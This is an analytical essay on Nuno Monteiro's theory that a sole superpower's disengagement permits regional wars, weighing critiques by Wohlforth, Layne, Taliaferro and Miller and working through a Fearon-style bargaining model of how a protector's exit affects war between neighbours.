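# Disengagement by a Dominant Power and the Regional Wars It Permits

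## What the prediction says and the terms it uses

In international relations, disengagement is a strategy in which the most powerful state leaves the balance of power in other regions alone. It gives up its alliances there, brings its troops home and lets other states change the existing order in their own favour. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro predicted that a sole superpower that disengaged would have little reason to fight wars itself. The states it left behind would compete without an outsider to restrain them, and some would go to war.

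The United States can either keep its dominant role and fight often against weaker states that defy it, or withdraw and accept more conflict, and more regional pressure to acquire nuclear weapons, in places where it no longer has much influence.

The strength of Monteiro's claim varies. In some places he writes that disengagement "makes room" for conflict among other states, or that it makes wars between major powers possible. Elsewhere he writes that it will produce regional wars, and once that it always does. The weaker version fits his theory better, because he holds that the distribution of power gives states incentives to fight and that leaders' decisions then determine whether they do. He does not try to predict which states will fight, nor does he claim that the total amount of war would rise. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015) discussed a book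 that Monteiro developed from the article. In his reply there, he wrote that the superpower's strategy affects the type of conflict in the world but not its level.

Monteiro acknowledged that he had little evidence for the prediction. The United States has not disengaged globally since the end of the Cold War, which he dates to 1989, so scholars have no record to test it against. He could cite only other analysts' fears. Robert Lieber, for example, expected that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have strong motives to acquire nuclear weapons, and that the larger Gulf states would compete more sharply. Lieber defends American primacy and his list is a forecast, so it is weak evidence.

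Monteiro argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that the United States gains enough economically from its position to justify the cost of frequent small wars, so he did not recommend disengagement. Disengagement would let other powers arm against each other, and their new forces would in time erode the American lead.

### Unipoles, hegemons, major powers and minor powers

Monteiro calls a sole great power a unipole. Under the definition he defended in 2015, a great power must pass two military tests. It must be able to defend itself well enough that even the strongest state could not count on beating it in an all-out war. It must also be able to sustain political and military operations in at least one important region beyond its own, on a scale similar to that of the strongest state. Only the United States passed the second test when he wrote. Its navy was larger than the world's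 other seventeen ocean-going fleets combined, and its forces could use more than 1,000 facilities in over 140 countries, by Monteiro's 2014 count.

Many writers also call the United States a hegemon. Monteiro uses that word only for a state strong enough to control how all others behave abroad. A regional hegemon has the same kind of control within one region. In a unipolar system, other states remain independent and often pursue policies that the unipole dislikes, especially on matters they care about more than it does. The theory does not cover hegemony, which the unipole might achieve if it could destroy every other state's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Monteiro thought this unlikely.

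Unipolarity is very rare by these definitions. Napoleon's France dominated much of the European continent but could not match British sea power. In the late 1940s, Soviet armies offset American strength on the Eurasian landmass. The theory therefore has only one case, the period since 1989.

Monteiro divides states other than the unipole into major and minor powers. Major powers could deter any attacker, including the unipole. In practice he identifies them by their nuclear weapons, and in 2011 he counted China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Every other state is a minor power, including both Japan and the Pacific island of Niue, although their economies differ in size by six orders of magnitude.

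Jeffrey Taliaferro, one of the reviewers in 2015, questioned a scheme that ranks Germany and Japan, which have large economies and capable armed forces, below North Korea. Monteiro conceded that the line is arbitrary but kept it as the simplest way to separate states that can defend themselves against anyone from states that cannot. The labels affect how one reads the prediction. In Monteiro's terms, a war between China and Japan would be between a major and a minor power. A minor power can become a major power by building nuclear weapons, so a withdrawal that pushed former allies to build them would change their category.

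### Three strategies towards the status quo

A unipole can take one of three attitudes to the status quo, which for Monteiro includes territorial arrangements, the political alignments of states and the global distribution of power. Under defensive dominance, it tries to preserve all three. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one to its own advantage, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq to install a friendlier government and end a suspected weapons programme. Under disengagement, it does not try to maintain any of them.

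The strategy can differ from region to region. In Monteiro's reading, the United States followed defensive dominance almost everywhere between 1990 and 2001, but largely disengaged from Africa after it left Somalia in 1994. It then turned to offensive dominance in the Middle East but kept its existing policy in Europe and East Asia.

The unipole gets the predicted peace for itself only if it withdraws completely from every region except its own, ending its alliances and security guarantees and recalling its forces. Monteiro classes anything less, including a regional withdrawal of this kind, as a selective form of defensive dominance. He puts in the same category offshore balancing, the proposal to intervene abroad only when a rival great power threatens to emerge. He considers partial withdrawal the worst option because regional wars follow and hostile minor powers still have reason to fear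 and resist the unipole.

American withdrawals since 1989 have all been partial, so they provide some evidence about the prediction's first part, on regional war, but almost nothing about its second, that complete disengagement would keep the United States out of wars. Taliaferro doubted that complete disengagement would ever be tested, since he could hardly imagine Washington ending all its alliances and giving up its bases short of a catastrophic economic collapse.

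### The argument for a unipolar peace

Monteiro was responding to William Wohlforth's *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), which argued that American predominance would last and would keep the world peaceful. Most scholars at the time expected that predominance to end quickly. Wohlforth reasoned that the American lead was so large that no other state could hope to win a contest for world leadership, so the rivalries that had led to the largest wars of the past would not arise. The lead would also reduce disputes among other states. Whichever side the United States took would win, so weaker states would have good reason to align with it and little to gain from challenging their neighbours. The United States also had the means and the motive to maintain institutions that eased local conflicts.

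The part about other states' disputes works only if the superpower takes an interest in them. Wohlforth wrote that the sole pole's advantages matter only to the degree that it is engaged, and *International Security*, which published the article, reported his view that the principal threat to the unipolar order was an American failure to stay involved abroad. But he treated continued engagement as the normal case and did not work out what would follow if the United States disengaged.

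Monteiro showed what this left open by listing the six kinds of war possible among great, major and minor powers, one for each pairing. The table compares the unipolar-peace argument with his own expectations.

| Who fights | Unipolar-peace argument | If the unipole defends the status quo | If the unipole disengages completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two great powers | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
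| The unipole and a major power | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The unipole and a minor power | Unlikely, since minor powers align with the unipole | Recurrent | Little incentive on either side |
| Two major powers | Unlikely, since the unipole prevents it | Unlikely | Possible |
| A major and a minor power | Argument applies with less force | Possible | More likely |
| Two minor powers | Argument applies with less force | Possible | More likely |

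"Unlikely" allows for exceptions. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought the Kargil war in 1999, when by Monteiro's own account the United States was pursuing defensive dominance in Asia.

Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, accepted the central correction, that American predominance alone does not explain why major powers have fought so little. He agreed that the explanation must include the American choice to provide security in the most important regions. He did not accept that unipolarity is warlike. Monteiro had calculated that great powers spent 59 percent of their years at war between 1990 and 2011, compared with 16 percent in the Cold War and 18 percent from 1816 to 1945. Wohlforth replied that because Monteiro counted only one great power after 1989, the figure was a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". He held that the years after 1990 were the most peaceful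 since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of dead or the chance that any given state is at war.

Wohlforth has the stronger argument, because a percentage based on one country's 22 years is weak evidence. But their exchange settles little about withdrawal, because the United States was engaged throughout those years and both men expect few wars among major powers when the unipole is engaged.

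### The American pacifier

The belief that outsiders can keep neighbours from competing is older than unipolarity. In 1984 the German writer Josef Joffe called the American presence in Europe a "pacifier". In Monteiro's summary of the idea, only forces from outside a region can hold off acute security competition, meaning the cycle of arming, alliance-making and crises among states that fear one another. If an outside power protects two neighbours, neither needs a large army against the other, so neither has much reason for alarm. Monteiro finds the same logic behind American guarantees to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the American role in Europe and the Middle East. His own claim is close to the reverse of the pacifier idea, that a dominant power's disengagement from a region permits war there.

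In a famous 1990 forecast, John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that Europe would slide back into conflict once the Cold War order ended. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, says this forecast proved highly inaccurate. That seems to count against the prediction that regional wars follow when a dominant power disengages. But American forces stayed in Europe, and in the 1990s Washington often enlarged its role there, so Europe's relative calm in that decade is little evidence of what would happen if the United States withdrew.

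### Whether the United States is still a unipole

Christopher Layne, who had argued since 1993 that new great powers would rise to balance the United States, denied in his 2015 review that the world was still unipolar. He thought Monteiro had saved his theory only by the way he defined a great power. Scholars have traditionally asked whether a state could hold its own in a war against another great power. Monteiro also required distant military reach, which conveniently excluded China. Layne argued that this requirement would also exclude eighteenth-century Prussia and the Soviet Union before the mid-1960s. The International Monetary Fund had announced in 2014 that China's economy, adjusted for differences in prices, had become the world's largest, and China was contesting American dominance in East Asia.

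Monteiro replied that definitions can only be more or less useful, and that his captured something Layne's missed. When the United States decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq, it did not have to worry about a Chinese military response, whereas during the Cold War it had to worry about a Soviet one. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet Union threatened Britain, France and Israel with retaliation, and the United States pressed its allies to pull back. This also suggests that Layne dated Soviet reach too late. Monteiro added that even a complete American exit from East Asia would not end unipolarity while China remained unable to sustain operations in another region. That is hard to reconcile with his 2011 article, which counts a hegemon in any major region as a rival great power.

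More recent assessments disagree largely because they measure different things. The Stimson Center paper combines economic, demographic and military indicators and finds "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China lead but states such as India, Japan, Germany and Turkey also matter. It cites an estimate by the foreign-policy analyst Mark Leonard that the American and communist camps of 1950 together produced 88 percent of world output, and that the same countries now produce 57 percent. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks, writing in the same year, preferred "partial unipolarity" and pointed to the reach of the American military and the position of the dollar. Both descriptions can be accurate, because wealth has spread much further than the ability to fight a long war on another continent.

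Whether the world is called unipolar matters less for a withdrawal than one might expect. Joffe described the American pacifier when there were two superpowers, so the idea that outside troops restrain neighbours never depended on there being only one. The United States also still has alliances and bases to withdraw. But a second great power might move into a region the first one leaves. Monteiro's theory assumes that an abandoned region is left to itself and that a threatened state there has no other great power to turn to. Those assumptions are weakest in East Asia, where an American departure could lead to Chinese dominance without a war, or to a war fought to prevent it. They are safer in regions where China cannot yet sustain a military presence.

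## How the theory gets from withdrawal to regional war

When the world has two or more great powers, a quarrel between small states tends to grow into a confrontation between great powers, because each side turns to its own sponsor. When there is only one great power, a unipole, neither side can call in a rival sponsor. The unipole can settle the quarrel if it is engaged, but if it has withdrawn, the local states have to deal with each other alone.

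Monteiro concludes that one can treat each region the unipole has left as a small international system in which the leading regional states take the place of great powers. He therefore applies existing research on systems with one, two or several great powers to these regions, and doesn't need a new theory of regional war.

Modeling each region on its own works only if regions are fairly separate, and some are not. India has to plan for war with China as well as with Pakistan, so a model of South Asia that leaves China out will wrongly predict what India does.

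The argument is also deductive. Monteiro offers no historical cases for his causes of war in two-power and many-power regions. Examples could show that these causes have operated somewhere, but not how often they would lead to war after a withdrawal.

### Regions with one dominant power

Monteiro expects few regions to have a single dominant power. If one state came to control an important region, even a unipole that had withdrawn would probably feel threatened. The new regional hegemon would also count as a great power, so the world would no longer be unipolar. A poorer or more remote region could have a dominant state without alarming distant states. He calls this "nested unipolarity", because the region has its own unipole within a unipolar world.

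Southern Africa comes close to this. South Africa has by far the largest economy there. In 1998 it sent troops into Lesotho, a small kingdom it surrounds, after a disputed election led to unrest and an army mutiny.

The neighbours of a regional unipole face what Monteiro calls "extreme self-help". They have no world government to appeal to, can't be sure what the stronger state intends, can't deter it, and have no great power to ally with. Weak states have always had the first three problems, but in Monteiro's view the lack of a great-power ally is new with unipolarity. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

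Monteiro describes two ways in which extreme self-help leads to war even when the stronger state only wants to keep things as they are. A weak state may build up its forces to protect itself, preferably with nuclear weapons, and the stronger state may attack before the buildup is complete. Or the weak state may try a small change, such as seizing a piece of territory, and misjudge what the stronger state will tolerate. If the stronger state wants to change things, war may also result from its making demands that the weak state cannot safely accept. Monteiro developed this account for the unipole and hostile minor powers, and he expects the same paths to war between a regional unipole and its neighbours.

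The parallel is imperfect because a regional unipole's neighbours still have a possible protector in the global unipole, which has only chosen to stay away. They may hope to bring it back, and the regional unipole may worry that it will return. Either thought could make a government more cautious.

The Western Hemisphere, which the United States dominates, also suggests that a region with one dominant power can be fairly quiet. Monteiro discusses it because none of its other states has nuclear weapons, which seems to contradict his theory. He argues that most of them have chosen to accommodate the United States, and that hostile ones such as Cuba and Venezuela know that a nuclear programme would invite attack. States near a smaller dominant power could also choose to accommodate it.

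### Regions with two or more leading powers

Most regions would have two leading powers or several. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about which arrangement is more peaceful, and Monteiro does not take a side. Following a 2006 survey by Mearsheimer, he lists two causes of war in regions with two leading powers and four in regions with several, and he expects significant conflict in both.

In a region with two leading powers, the weaker one has no third power nearby to ally with. If it falls behind, it has to rely on its own forces, which may not deter an attack. Pakistan had this problem in 1971. No other South Asian state could offset India, which defeated Pakistan in thirteen days and helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh.

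Two leading powers also concentrate on each other, which raises tension between them. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own within three weeks. The two countries fought the Kargil war the following year.

The more leading powers a region has, the more pairs of states can come into conflict. Two powers form one pair, three form three, and five form ten. In the Gulf, Iraq fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and its invasion of Kuwait in 1990 made an enemy of Saudi Arabia as well.

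Power in such a region is less likely to be balanced until states form alliances, and in the meantime several of them may gang up on one. Russia, Prussia and Austria did this to Poland, dividing up all of its territory between 1772 and 1795.

Leaders also find it harder to judge relative strength when they have to guess who will join whom. In June 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece, its allies in a war against the Ottoman Empire that had just ended. Romania and the Ottomans then joined the war against Bulgaria, which had lost by August.

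Finally, states that fear the same aggressor may each wait for another to stop it, which scholars call buck-passing. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and he defeated Prussia the next year.

The last three of these examples come from Europe before 1914, when conquest was more common. Monteiro calls territorial conquest a daunting task in an age of nationalism and expects it to be rare, even for a unipole. It should be harder still for a regional power, so the partition of Poland is a poor guide to what states would do now. Miscalculation and buck-passing don't depend on conquest, so they apply more easily to the present.

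### What the unipole must do to stay out of war

The theory also predicts that a disengaged unipole will itself be at peace, but only if its withdrawal is complete and global. Of the six grand strategies Monteiro compares, only isolationism meets these conditions. An isolationist unipole uses force only to protect its own survival and territory.

Withdrawal must be complete because even a defensive American presence frightens states it does not protect. If the United States took half its troops out of South Korea but kept the alliance, North Korea would still face a much stronger state that had promised to fight for its rival, and would still want weapons that could deter an attack.

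Withdrawal must be global because states learn from what happens elsewhere. If the unipole keeps its dominant role in one region, Monteiro argues, hostile states will appear there, and minor powers in other regions will see how dangerous their own position is and arm as though the unipole were still nearby.

Monteiro has some evidence that fear spreads in this way. About two weeks after Baghdad fell to American forces in 2003, North Korean officials told the Americans that they had nuclear weapons. But the United States was already deeply involved in North Korea's region, so the case doesn't show how a state would react if American forces had left its region. Fear of the unipole can also make a distant state give in. In his reply in the 2015 roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro noted that Libya gave up its nuclear programme shortly after the invasion of Iraq, under an implicit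 threat of force.

Monteiro argues that a partial withdrawal combines the dangers of leaving and staying. Local powers can fight where the dominant power has left, and hostile minor powers still arm against it where it remains. Its behaviour also becomes harder to predict because it might come back to places it has left, so weak states there will plan for its return.

Wars in the regions where the unipole remains could also make things worse elsewhere, because a unipole fighting one hostile state is less able to manage disputes between others. Monteiro points out that the Kargil war began in May 1999, while the United States was bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The war ended in July, after the bombing had stopped, when President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw. However, Monteiro acknowledges that Pakistan had planned such an operation years earlier and that the timing may have been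 a coincidence.

Fear of an unpredictable unipole is a plausible part of this argument, but Monteiro doesn't show that it would be as strong as fear of one that is present. A state that sees American bases close across the border may still worry about their return, but it would probably worry less and have more warning. If so, a partial withdrawal could reduce the unipole's wars without ending them.

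### Taliaferro's objection

Taliaferro doubted that complete disengagement would ever be tried, partly because of how Monteiro had set up the theory. The United States can follow offensive or defensive dominance in one region at a time, but it counts as disengaged only if it stays out of the balance of power everywhere beyond the Western Hemisphere while keeping the world's strongest military. Taliaferro noted that other proposals for a smaller American role are less strict. He also thought that the United States had already invested too much in its position to give it up.

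Monteiro agreed that he could not foresee the United States disengaging. He had included disengagement because he wanted his theory to cover any unipolar system, and a unipole could in principle choose that strategy. He also thought including it was useful in practice because it gave people a reason to doubt that an American withdrawal would make the world more peaceful.

If the objection is right and no government will ever withdraw completely from every region, the theory's prediction of peace for the unipole has little bearing on policy. Its prediction of regional war still matters, because local powers could fight once the unipole has left their region, whatever it does elsewhere.

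Monteiro thinks a unipole might withdraw under pressures such as wars that overstretch its forces and opposition at home that grows as costs add up. These pressures also point towards a partial withdrawal, because governments facing them usually want to end a particular war or save money, and they can do both without giving up every alliance. Stuenkel (2015), a Brazil-based political analyst, raised a similar problem in his review of the 2014 book. He asked how American politicians would persuade voters worried about health care and schools to keep paying for bases around the world once China's economy was much larger.

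The theory also has an internal difficulty, because Monteiro expects even a disengaged unipole to feel threatened if one state comes to dominate an important region. A strategy of returning to prevent this is not disengagement by his definition. But if the unipole would not return, a rival great power could emerge, and the theory would stop applying. A unipole that stays completely disengaged for long therefore needs other regions to remain divided without its help.

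### Conflict cost and competition cost

In his 2014 book *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro added a way for the unipole to compare strategies. A strategy's "conflict cost" is the amount of war it is likely to involve the unipole in. Its "competition cost" is the risk that it will lead major powers to build up their forces until the unipole has a rival.

Monteiro expects the unipole to weigh these costs against what it gains from being the only great power. In a 2013 outline of the book, he wrote that when the gains are larger than the costs of war, the unipole will choose the strategy most likely to preserve its lead, even if this means regular fighting. When the costs are larger, he expects it either to disengage or to try to change the world further in its own favour.

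The table sets out what the theory implies for each strategy, assuming that the unipole doesn't try to hold back other states' economies.

| Strategy | Conflict cost for the unipole | Competition cost for the unipole |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Frequent wars with hostile minor powers | None |
| Offensive dominance | Frequent wars with hostile minor powers | High where a rising major power feels threatened, low elsewhere |
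| Partial withdrawal | Wars with hostile minor powers continue | Major powers in the abandoned regions arm |
| Complete disengagement | Little or none | Major powers in every other region arm |

Monteiro calls the combination of defensive dominance and tolerance of other states' economic growth "defensive accommodation". In the chapter *The Sources of Conflict under Unipolarity*, Monteiro (2014) describes it as the only strategy with no competition cost. It has a conflict cost, but he thinks the United States can afford it. Stuenkel reports Monteiro's supporting figure, that American defence spending had not gone above 5 percent of national output in the previous two decades.

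The claim that abandoned major powers will arm depends on Monteiro's explanation of why they don't arm now. A state with nuclear weapons can be almost certain of surviving, so it doesn't need to match the unipole's conventional forces. He uses this to explain why China had built only regional forces and a limited nuclear arsenal, although its economy was larger relative to the American economy than the Soviet economy had ever been. He thinks China's restraint also depends on the United States letting China's economy grow and preserving the status quo in East Asia.

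Disengagement would end the second of these. Monteiro expects the major powers in an abandoned region to arm against each other, since no outsider would be keeping the status quo in place. Their forces would grow relative to American ones, even if they were not aimed at the United States. He adds that this competition cost depends on the region. The United States incurred none from its wars in the Middle East, he argues, because no state there has an economy large enough to support a great power. The same reasoning suggests that leaving the Middle East would bring little competition cost.

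Monteiro's own arguments elsewhere raise two problems for this claim. First, by his definition, a great power must be able to fight a sustained war outside its own region, but a state that fears its neighbours will mostly buy weapons for use close to home. When Beckley and Layne pointed to China's military growth in the 2015 roundtable, Monteiro replied that regional forces, even impressive ones, did not show that China would seek the ability to fight far away. If so, an arms race between neighbours need not produce a rival to the unipole either.

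The second problem is nuclear deterrence. Layne argued that Monteiro was inconsistent, because if nuclear weapons make a state safe, they should do so whatever strategy the unipole follows. Monteiro answered that an aggressive unipole could still threaten a nuclear state's long-term survival by holding back its economy or pushing into its region. That answer does not cover disengagement, because a disengaged unipole does neither. The threat would have to come from neighbours, and nuclear weapons should deter them too.

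The argument is stronger for rich states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, which would have more to fear from their neighbours if American protection ended. If they armed themselves, they could alarm the nuclear states around them. But this is a less direct route to a rival great power than the one Monteiro describes, and he expected any rival to be a long way off. He wrote in 2015 that China would need at least two decades to match American military reach, even if it made this its highest priority. Great-power competition may therefore be a real danger, but one too distant to influence a government that wants to save money now.

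### Whether withdrawal permits war or produces it

Monteiro lists six causes of war in regions with two or more leading powers. They support his claim that disengagement makes room for war, but not his stronger claim that it always produces regional wars. He says, for example, that deterrence is less likely to succeed, that mutual focus increases the odds of conflict, and that several powers have ample opportunities to pass the buck. These causes make war more likely, but even together they do not make it certain.

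These causes are also present in peacetime. Argentina and Brazil have been South America's rival leading powers for most of its modern history, but they have not fought each other since 1852. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Monteiro could answer that the unipole cannot disengage from South America because it is in the unipole's own region. Even so, the case shows that two neighbouring powers can face the conditions he describes for well over a century without going to war.

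Monteiro rejected Layne's argument that a unipole's "very nature" leads it to fight, because something constant cannot explain why the level of conflict varies. A similar objection applies to his own theory, since the number of leading powers in a region changes slowly while wars start and stop. Monteiro can fairly reply that the unipole's presence does change, and that he never tried to predict which states would fight. But once the unipole has left, his theory does not explain why one two-power region would go to war and another would not.

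Monteiro's use of the earlier debate is also one-sided. Scholars who listed the dangers of having several great powers were usually arguing that two were safer, and those who listed the dangers of having two were arguing the reverse. A state in a region with several powers may suffer from buck-passing, but it can also find allies, which a state in a two-power region cannot. Two powers that watch each other closely may be tense, but they are less likely to misjudge who their enemy is. He keeps the dangers from both sides of the debate and leaves out the advantages, so both kinds of region unsurprisingly look warlike in his theory.

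The argument needs three further conditions to get from an opportunity for war to an actual war. Some state must want something from a neighbour badly enough to fight for it, and must have held back because of the unipole. The two sides must also fail to reach a settlement that would spare them the losses of war, and the number of powers does not determine whether bargaining fails. Finally, nothing else, such as a local alliance or the neighbours' own nuclear weapons, can take over the unipole's restraining role. Each condition will hold in some regions and not in others.

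In his 2012 review of the article, Wohlforth described the American military interventions since 1991 as "permitted but not dictated" by unipolarity. He thought the distinction mattered because it left room for governments to learn from bad experiences. After the wars in Korea and Vietnam, he noted, Washington turned to proxy wars and covert operations, although there were still two superpowers and American strategy had not changed. Regional wars after a withdrawal can be described the same way, because governments that have been left alone can also learn from a destructive war, whether their own or someone else's.

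In his reply in the 2015 roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Monteiro makes a third, weaker version of the claim, that there is no reason to expect an abandoned region to be more peaceful than it would be in a world with two or more great powers. This compares the region with the Cold War or earlier periods, not with a region where the unipole has stayed. The claim is also open to doubt. Wohlforth pointed out that alliances can spread or prolong wars, and that many scholars think the rivalry between the superpowers made regional conflicts far deadlier. A region that no great power cares about would at least avoid the effects of such a rivalry.

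These versions require different evidence. One region that stayed peaceful after a complete withdrawal would refute the claim that withdrawal always produces war. A single case, whether of peace or war, can't settle whether withdrawal only makes war more likely. That would require comparing how often wars begin in similar regions with and without an outside protector.

### Miller's alternative: borders and nations

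In *States, Nations, and the Great Powers* (2007), the political scientist Benjamin Miller argued that a region's tendency towards war depends mainly on how well its state borders fit the nations that live there. A poor fit gives states more to fight about, because some groups want a state of their own and some governments want to rule members of their nation who live in neighbouring states.

In Miller's theory, the effect of the great powers depends on how well a region's borders match its nations. Where they match badly, an outside power can suppress quarrels but not resolve them, and they may turn violent if it leaves. Its departure has much less effect where borders and nations match. Miller therefore considers whether states have a reason to fight, while Monteiro counts how many strong states a region contains.

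The two theories give different forecasts for several regions. Western Europe has several leading powers, so Monteiro's theory implies significant conflict there if the United States left. Miller's implies much less danger, because few western Europeans want to redraw their borders by force. Both theories predict danger on the Korean peninsula, Monteiro's because South Korea would have lost its protector against a nuclear-armed neighbour, and Miller's because two states claim to represent one nation.

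Miller had already connected great powers with regional wars in *The Great Powers and Regional Conflicts*, written in the 1990s soon after the wars in the Gulf and the Balkans. He observed that regional conflicts varied much more from place to place after the Cold War, because the superpowers' rivalry no longer constrained them all in the same way. He thought the end of the Cold War had strongly influenced the outbreak of the Gulf crisis. He attributed the Balkan crisis partly to the disappearance of Soviet power, and wrote that Western disengagement had affected how it was handled.

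Central Europe after 1989 suggests that Miller's theory also needs to take account of outsiders. In parts of the region, state borders did not match where national groups lived. About 1.6 million Hungarians lived in Romania, which borders Hungary, in the early 1990s, yet the two states did not fight after Soviet power collapsed. Both wanted to join NATO and the European Union, which gave them a strong reason to settle their differences. This agrees with Miller's claim that outside powers can keep a badly divided region quiet, but it also means that the region had a new source of restraint, so it was never really left alone.

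The fit between borders and nations is also hard to measure before a war. National feeling can be weak for decades until a politician makes use of it, and people who already know that a war took place will easily see a mismatch. Still, Miller's theory, unlike Monteiro's, can be used to predict that withdrawing from the Balkans or the Middle East would be riskier than withdrawing from western Europe.

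## A worked model of what changes when a protector leaves

Both sides lose by fighting a war. Two neighbours that can guess how a war would end could agree on that result in advance and avoid those losses, whether or not an outside power protects one of them. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a good explanation of war must show why the two sides fail to reach such a deal. By that standard, Monteiro's causes of war, such as miscalculation and buck-passing, are incomplete explanations.

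### Why two states would rather settle

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, both claim an oilfield worth 100. If they fight, each spends 10, and A wins the whole field with probability 0.7. War is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B. These add up to 80 because the war costs them 20 in total. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 makes both at least as well off as fighting.

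Fearon states this in general terms. Let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of fighting. Both sides prefer any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to war. This range exists however lopsided the odds are, as long as war costs something. A stronger state should therefore be able to get a better deal without a war.

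The result assumes that the prize is divisible and that governments don't enjoy gambling. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a deal is possible even when the prize is indivisible, because the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. But the loser would have no reason to accept the outcome.

Fearon put most weight on two explanations for why bargaining fails. One is that governments know things their rivals don't, such as how hard they are willing to fight, and have reasons to mislead them about it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war but at least one would later break it. A protector's departure can affect bargaining in either way.

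### When power is about to shift

Now let the oilfield yield 100 in each of two periods, today and tomorrow. If the two sides fight today, each loses 10 once and the winner gets the field in both periods. A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow, because B is building up its forces. In each period B proposes a split, and A either accepts it or attacks.

Attacking today is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A. If A waits, an attack tomorrow will be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so B will offer A no more than 10 then. Even if B hands over everything today, peace gives A at most 100 + 10 = 110, so A attacks.

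Both sides could do better than war. If A received 66 in each period, it would have 132 and B would have 68, while war is worth only 50 to B. But tomorrow B would have no reason to hand over 66 to a neighbour that could get only 10 by fighting, and A knows this today. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear invasion. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Neighbours with no great-power ambitions may behave differently.

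Powell's general condition for such wars is a shift in power between one period and the next that exceeds the bargaining surplus, the part of the total prize left after each side takes what it could secure by fighting. Here the total is 200, of which A can secure 130 and B 50, so the surplus is 20. Tomorrow B will be able to secure 70, a rise of 20, which equals the surplus and puts the example on the borderline. The most B could credibly promise A for tomorrow is 100 − 70 = 30, which would bring A's total to 130 and leave it indifferent between peace and war. A attacks because B sets tomorrow's terms and offers only 10. If A's chance fell to 0.1 instead of 0.2, war would follow regardless of who set the terms.

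### Adding a protector and taking it away

If B has a protector that reduces any attacker's payoff by 40, attacking today is worth 90 to A. Attacking tomorrow would lose A 30, so B doesn't need to offer anything tomorrow. B can still offer up to 100 today, which is more than 90, so peace holds.

Suppose A is unsure whether the protector will act and puts the probability at *q*. Attacking today is then worth 130 − 40*q*. If *q* is at least 0.25, an attack tomorrow is no longer worthwhile, so peace can't give A more than 100. A keeps the peace only if 130 − 40*q* is 100 or less, which requires *q* of at least 0.75. A's expected loss from the protector's response must therefore be at least 30. A smaller force that is certain to fight and would inflict a loss of 30 deters A as well as a larger one that would inflict a loss of 40 but has a one-in-four chance of staying out.

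Now suppose that B isn't arming and A's chance stays at 0.7. An attack tomorrow would be worth 60, so B would have to offer 60 tomorrow, and peace could give A up to 160 over the two periods. That is more than the 130 A could get by attacking today, so the neighbours settle without a protector.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | Protector | Attacking today is worth | Peace is worth at most | Result |
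|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.2 | None | 130 | 110 | War |
| Falls to 0.2 | Even odds of acting | 110 | 100 | War |
| Falls to 0.2 | Certain to act | 90 | 100 | Peace |
| Stays at 0.7 | None | 130 | 160 | Peace |
| Stays at 0.7 | Certain to act | 90 | 120 | Peace |

In the last two rows, the protector's exit changes the terms of the peace but does not cause a war. B had to give up 90 of the 200 while it had protection, and must now give up 130. That loss is heavy enough that a government in B's position would call the withdrawal a disaster.

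The exit is dangerous when it coincides with a shift in power, and it can also cause that shift. A state that has lost its protector has good reason to arm, perhaps with nuclear weapons, as Monteiro expects former allies to do. The exit then both removes the extra cost of 40 and gives A a reason to attack before B is ready. B would do better to stay weak if A could verify this, since B would keep 70 in peace and expect only 50 from war. But an abandoned government might not accept permanent weakness, and even if it did, A might not believe it.

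In this model, a slow departure is therefore better. If the protector stays until B's new forces are ready, A can get 90 by attacking today or up to 110 by waiting, so it waits. If the protector leaves before B arms, A attacks.

An outsider could also keep the peace by controlling its own client. Fearon's commitment problem arises because no third party can guarantee the agreement. If the protector could force B to hand over 66 tomorrow, A would have no reason to attack today, even if the protector never threatened A. An outsider with influence over both neighbours can deter attacks and enforce bargains, and the neighbours lose both when it leaves.

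### How a doubtful promise can cause a war

So far A and B have agreed about what the protector would do. If they disagree, a promise can cause a war that would not have happened without it.

In a single period, suppose A would win a war with probability 0.7. With no protector, B offers 60 and A accepts. With a protector that both sides trust, attacking is worth only 20 to A, so B offers 20 and A accepts. If B trusts the protector's promise but A thinks there is a 50% chance it will be kept, B still offers 20. A values an attack at 70 − 10 − 0.5 × 40 = 40, which is more than the offer, so it attacks.

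If B had known of A's doubts, it would have offered 40 and kept 60, far more than the 20 it can expect from a war. Talking may not solve this, because A would get a higher offer if B believed that A doubted the promise, whether or not it did. B also wants A to think that B's protector is firm, whatever the protector has said in private. Fearon lists the intentions of third states among the things one government may know and its rival may not.

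B might also see the danger and accept it. Suppose it thinks that A either trusts the promise and will accept 20, or doubts it and will insist on 40. If B offers 40, it keeps 60 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 if A accepts and gets a war worth 20 to B if A refuses. The low offer is better for B on average if it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to trust the promise. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return.

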